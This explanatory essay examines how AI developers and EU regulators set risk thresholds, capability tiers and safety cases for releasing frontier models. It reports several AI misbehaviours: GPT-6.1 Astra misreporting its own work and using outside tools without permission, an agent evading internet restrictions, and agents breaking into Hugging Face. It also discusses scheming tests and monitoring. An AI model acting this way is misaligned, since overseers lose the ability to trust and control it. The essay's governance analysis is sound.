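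The safety margin comes closest to a requirement for confidence, because a developer that trusts its tests less needs a larger margin. But the code doesn't specify how large the margin must be. Two signatories could both claim to be following the code even if one holds a model back when its experts see a 2% chance that the model has reached a dangerous tier, and the other does so only when its experts see a 30% chance.

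The *Frontier Governance Framework* that OpenAI (2026) published in May is meant to satisfy both the Californian law and the EU code. It covers "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. It gives figures for the size of the harm but describes how likely the harm has to be only as "material".

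The EU began enforcing its rules for these models on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models itself and request corrective measures. It sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some questions were about safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The answers may show officials how a provider decided to deploy, but officials have no agreed level of confidence to compare that decision with.

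Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that providers still decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. Outsiders could then see which threshold a provider had used, though the taxonomy wouldn't produce a common one.

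### Capability tiers and words for risk

Developers' own policies grade models by what they can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 rules out deploying a model with "High" capability until OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model with "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards against these risks during development. The 2026 framework uses three tiers, summarised here for two of the risks.

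| Tier | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives help similar to public sources, or material help with known methods | Adds little to public information, or gives experts minor help |
| 2 | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery of usable flaws | Gives novices meaningful help in making known threats |
| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a biological threat without human help |

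OpenAI also has tiers for loss of control, which it describes as largely exploratory. It has published none for harmful manipulation, although the EU code asks for tiers for all four risks. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand.

When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has reached a higher tier, it has sometimes treated the model as if it had. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, concluded that GPT-6 Astra had Critical capability in cybersecurity, after OpenAI had earlier said only that it might. Assuming the higher tier when in doubt is a good precaution, given how badly experts have underestimated AI progress. But it still requires a threshold for ruling a tier out. If testers see a 3% chance that a model is in the top tier, somebody has to decide whether that is low enough. OpenAI describes the decision as a "holistic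 judgment" based on all the evidence.

OpenAI must then judge whether its safeguards bring the remaining risk within "acceptable levels", allowing for "appropriate safety margins". It estimates the severity and probability of harm for three of the four risks. It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could undermine that justification, which are much like defeaters identified in advance. But OpenAI's rules for accepting risk set no numerical threshold, and it doesn't publish the probabilities alongside them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which helped bring safety cases into the field, is no more specific and uses "safe enough" interchangeably with "does not pose unacceptable risk".

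Google DeepMind has relied on a similar judgement. Under its February 2025 framework, a model that reached one of its "Critical Capability Levels" could go on general release only after an internal governance body found the safety case adequate.

Anthropic describes the risk in words, rating it "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Reporting the higher rating was useful, but readers can't tell how large the change was. If "very low" meant one in 10,000 and "low" meant one in 1,000, the risk had risen tenfold. It could equally have doubled, or Anthropic could have become less sure of its evidence. Readers also can't tell from the two ratings which word would have stopped a release.

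xAI published numerical criteria for deployment in August 2025. A model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, and should be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on a test called MASK. An advantage of these limits is that anyone with access to the model could check them. But the limits apply only to failure rates on tests, and xAI didn't specify how confident it had to be that a model meeting them was safe. They are also lenient. If a model answers one restricted query in 20, and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

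Murray and colleagues' more general objection to capability thresholds is that capability is only the source of a risk. The harm also depends on who uses the model, whom they attack and what else has to go right for them. Two developers could put equally capable models in the same tier even though one sells only to vetted customers and the other sells to anybody.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

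In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after launching GPT-6 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the new model had regressed in two areas. It was more deceptive, and didn't always tell users the truth about what it had and hadn't done. It would also go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

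OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models the week before, after an agent got around its internet restrictions. OpenAI told the Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate case. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of the company holding back a model "when we need more time to meet our safety standards".

The public account doesn't specify those standards. Jain compared the model with its predecessor, so OpenAI may require each new model to be no worse than the last, or it may have a fixed limit that only the new model exceeded. "Regressed" would be accurate whether the rate of deception rose from 1% to 3% or from 0.01% to 0.03%. A rule based on the predecessor would be a poor guarantee of safety, because a model that matched an unsafe predecessor would pass.

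Knowing how GPT-6 Astra scored on the same tests would help. If OpenAI released a model that deceived users in 1% of tests and rejected one that did so in 3%, outsiders could infer that OpenAI's limit was between those rates, provided it had based the decisions on that test. The record also omits how many tests OpenAI ran, how confident its staff were in the results, who made the decision, and whether anyone had written a safety case.

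Safety may not have been the only reason for the cancellation. According to thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as the normal course of business because the model wouldn't have been good for users. A model that misreports its own work is both dangerous and a bad product, so OpenAI didn't have to give up much for safety. We would learn more about how strict OpenAI's standards are if it held back a model that customers would have liked.

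### Safety cases for training, and the safety engineers' critique

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

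IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under the guidelines, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run would be held accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. The guidelines also include pre-mortems, in which staff set out their dissent in advance, much as experts list reasons they might be wrong.

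When each manager has a veto, the decision depends on the least confident one. If three managers are 99%, 97% and 90% confident that a run is safe, and each requires 95%, the third would stop the run even though their average confidence is just over 95%. This arrangement is sensible when an error could do great harm. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff.

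The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines recommend "blocking thresholds" for checks on whether a model can tell it is being tested. A blocking threshold is a pass mark for a test, and someone still has to judge what the result implies about the safety of the training run.

By covering training, OpenAI partly answers the main complaint of Feakins and colleagues, that AI safety cases come too late. They argue that developers justify safety cases by their record in aviation and nuclear power, and that this justification fails unless developers also adopt the methods behind that record. Engineers in those industries first identify the hazards and remove those they can. They reduce the risk from the rest, log what they did, and decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The safety case then explains and defends this work. Feakins and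 colleagues warn that without the work, a developer may produce "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision already made, as the Nimrod's safety case did.

They also object to splitting a safety case by stage, for instance into one for early training and another for release, since choices at one stage affect the next. OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and its November policy requires a separate safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it moves to customers. Splitting by stage is reasonable if reviewers at each stage reconsider the doubts left over from the last. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments) because it can't yet fully rely on the model's alignment. Reviewers might accept a doubt about deception at that stage because the model can't reach the internet.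 That reason no longer applies once customers connect the model to their own tools, so the next review has to reconsider the doubt.

The critique is weaker where it judges a method by whether it is customary. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI researchers for proposing "risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous, partly because authorities such as the UK's Ministry of Defence have rejected such cases for military equipment. But teams that judge their own systems are prone to motivated reasoning, and a risk case could still be a useful check on that.

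Feakins and colleagues don't provide the missing threshold either. In their example, a training technique reduced measured scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and they say the developer might accept the rest as residual risk. Whether the developer should accept it depends on what harm the remaining failures could cause and how closely the tests resemble real use. Their model safety argument includes claims that a risk is "sufficiently controlled", but the results that would support those claims are left as the placeholder "X%".

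They do point to the British principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, which would at least require a developer to justify not reducing risk further. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring OpenAI added after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July has a computing overhead of about 20%. An assessor would need to know how much risk a further 20% would remove to decide whether it would be grossly disproportionate, and OpenAI hasn't published an estimate.

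### Proposals for numerical risk thresholds

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed stating directly how much risk is too much. For example, a threshold might limit how many percentage points an AI system may add to the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They consider such a threshold more principled than a capability threshold, because it concerns the harm people want to avoid, but harder to evaluate reliably.

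Later researchers have tried to supply the estimates. Murray and colleagues' method multiplies how often attackers start a sequence of events by the probability that they complete it and the resulting damage. They want to be able to claim, for instance, 90% confidence that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion if a model scores above a given level on a benchmark. This form is better than a bare limit on damage because it also states a level of confidence. A claim supporting release would instead need to give high confidence that the damage will stay below the limit.

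Murray and colleagues also describe a coarser approach by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), who sort risks into ten levels using bands for severity and likelihood. For likelihood, they multiply the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. The bands span orders of magnitude, so experts who disagree by a factor of two will often choose the same band. Present evidence supports about that much precision, although two similar risks can still land in different bands if they are close to a boundary.

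The main objection is that present estimates aren't good enough to decide whether to release a model. Suppose a regulator had used SaferAI's pilot study of AI-assisted malware to ban any model that raised criminals' chance of success by more than 20 percentage points. For a model that could solve the hardest puzzle, the decision would have depended on who sat on the panel. Two experts expected a rise of 13 points and would have approved the model, while the other three expected at least 45 and would have rejected it.

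Jackson and colleagues add that traditional risk assessment assumes engineers can specify most failures in advance. A language model works in open-ended settings, and its errors can be hard to notice. The calculated total leaves out any failure that nobody has listed, so a model could meet a numerical limit because its developer didn't think of some of the ways it could fail.

Koessler and colleagues largely accept that the estimates are too unreliable, and recommend that developers use risk thresholds to inform decisions but not to settle them. A developer would first choose a tolerable level of risk, then estimate which capabilities would take a model above that level and use them to set a capability threshold. It would make decisions about each new model mainly by testing the model against the capability threshold. If risk estimates became more reliable, developers could use them more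 directly.

This is the most sensible arrangement for now. The experts can spend months on the estimate because they aren't delaying the release of a finished model, and they can't adjust it to suit a particular model. But an error in the estimate affects every model the developer compares with the threshold, and the estimate becomes outdated as attackers learn and defences change. The developer should therefore publish the risk level and the reasoning behind each capability threshold, and revise them on a schedule. Outsiders can't check a threshold such as "meaningful help for novices" if it isn't based on a risk estimate.

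Some researchers and diplomats would rather prohibit certain risks altogether, as treaties do for chemical and biological weapons. With such red lines, nobody would have to decide how much benefit justifies a given chance of catastrophe. But developers would still need enough confidence that a model hadn't crossed a line, and someone would have to decide how much is enough.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which appeared around 1 December 2026, instead proposes capability thresholds based on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and other evaluations. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards each time their models passed a further threshold. At the first threshold, the main criterion would be whether people can still monitor the model.

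Perplexity is easy to calculate but only distantly related to harm. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. Even with a perfect measure, the proposal would determine only when a developer has to show that its safeguards are sufficient, without defining "sufficient".

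### Who should set the threshold

OpenAI's leaders decide whether to deploy a system, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group and with oversight from a board committee. It makes sense to involve the developer because it knows the system best and can respond within hours when a test goes wrong. But the developer would bear only part of the loss from a disaster, so it may require too little confidence before deploying.

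Competition makes this worse. OpenAI says that it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories have comparable standards, and that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The most lenient developer can also account for most of the public's risk. Suppose ten developers each release one model, and whether each safety claim is true is independent of the others. If all ten developers are justifiably 99.9% confident in their claims, there is about a 1% chance that at least one claim is false. If one developer is only 95% confident, the chance rises to almost 6%.

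A common industry standard would reduce this problem. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its members would understand the technology, and a shared threshold would protect careful companies from less careful rivals. But the members would also have an interest in setting a threshold that their next models can meet. The people at risk would need seats on the body, or a regulator that could overrule it.

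Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds. The EU's AI Office already has powers to investigate, but the code it relies on lets signatories set the criteria. According to DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code requires each provider to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. This makes it harder for people to assume that a colleague has accepted the remaining risk. But it doesn't follow that the person who owns the risk inside the company should also decide how much the public must tolerate.

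Feakins and colleagues say that regulators, users and developers all need to help decide how much residual risk to tolerate. People who never use the system should also have a say, since a cyberattack or an engineered disease would affect them too. OpenAI appears to agree in principle. It says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes it as saying that decisions about self-improving AI must depend on "informed democratic choices". InfoCom notes that OpenAI's December proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

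Public officials can intervene without an invitation from the developer. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its safeguards. A court can stop a release quickly, but it has to rule on one company and one set of facts, so it is badly placed to design a graded scale for the whole industry.

It would be better if elected legislators decided which harms matter most and roughly what chance of each is tolerable. They can weigh the interests of people who gain from AI against those of people who only bear the risk, and voters can remove them. A regulator would turn those limits into bands, with a required level of confidence and rules for obtaining it. The developer would write the safety case, and independent assessors would judge whether it reached the required level. The developer would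 then no longer set the standard for its own system, though legislators could still choose badly and the regulator would have to revise the bands as models improved.

National legislators can't represent everyone at risk. Someone in Kenya could lose their savings or their life to a model that a Californian company released under rules made in Sacramento or Brussels. OpenAI has called for international standards that define high-quality evidence and set a minimum rigour for safeguards. These would make safety cases easier to compare across borders, but governments would still have to agree on how much risk one country's companies may impose on another country's people.
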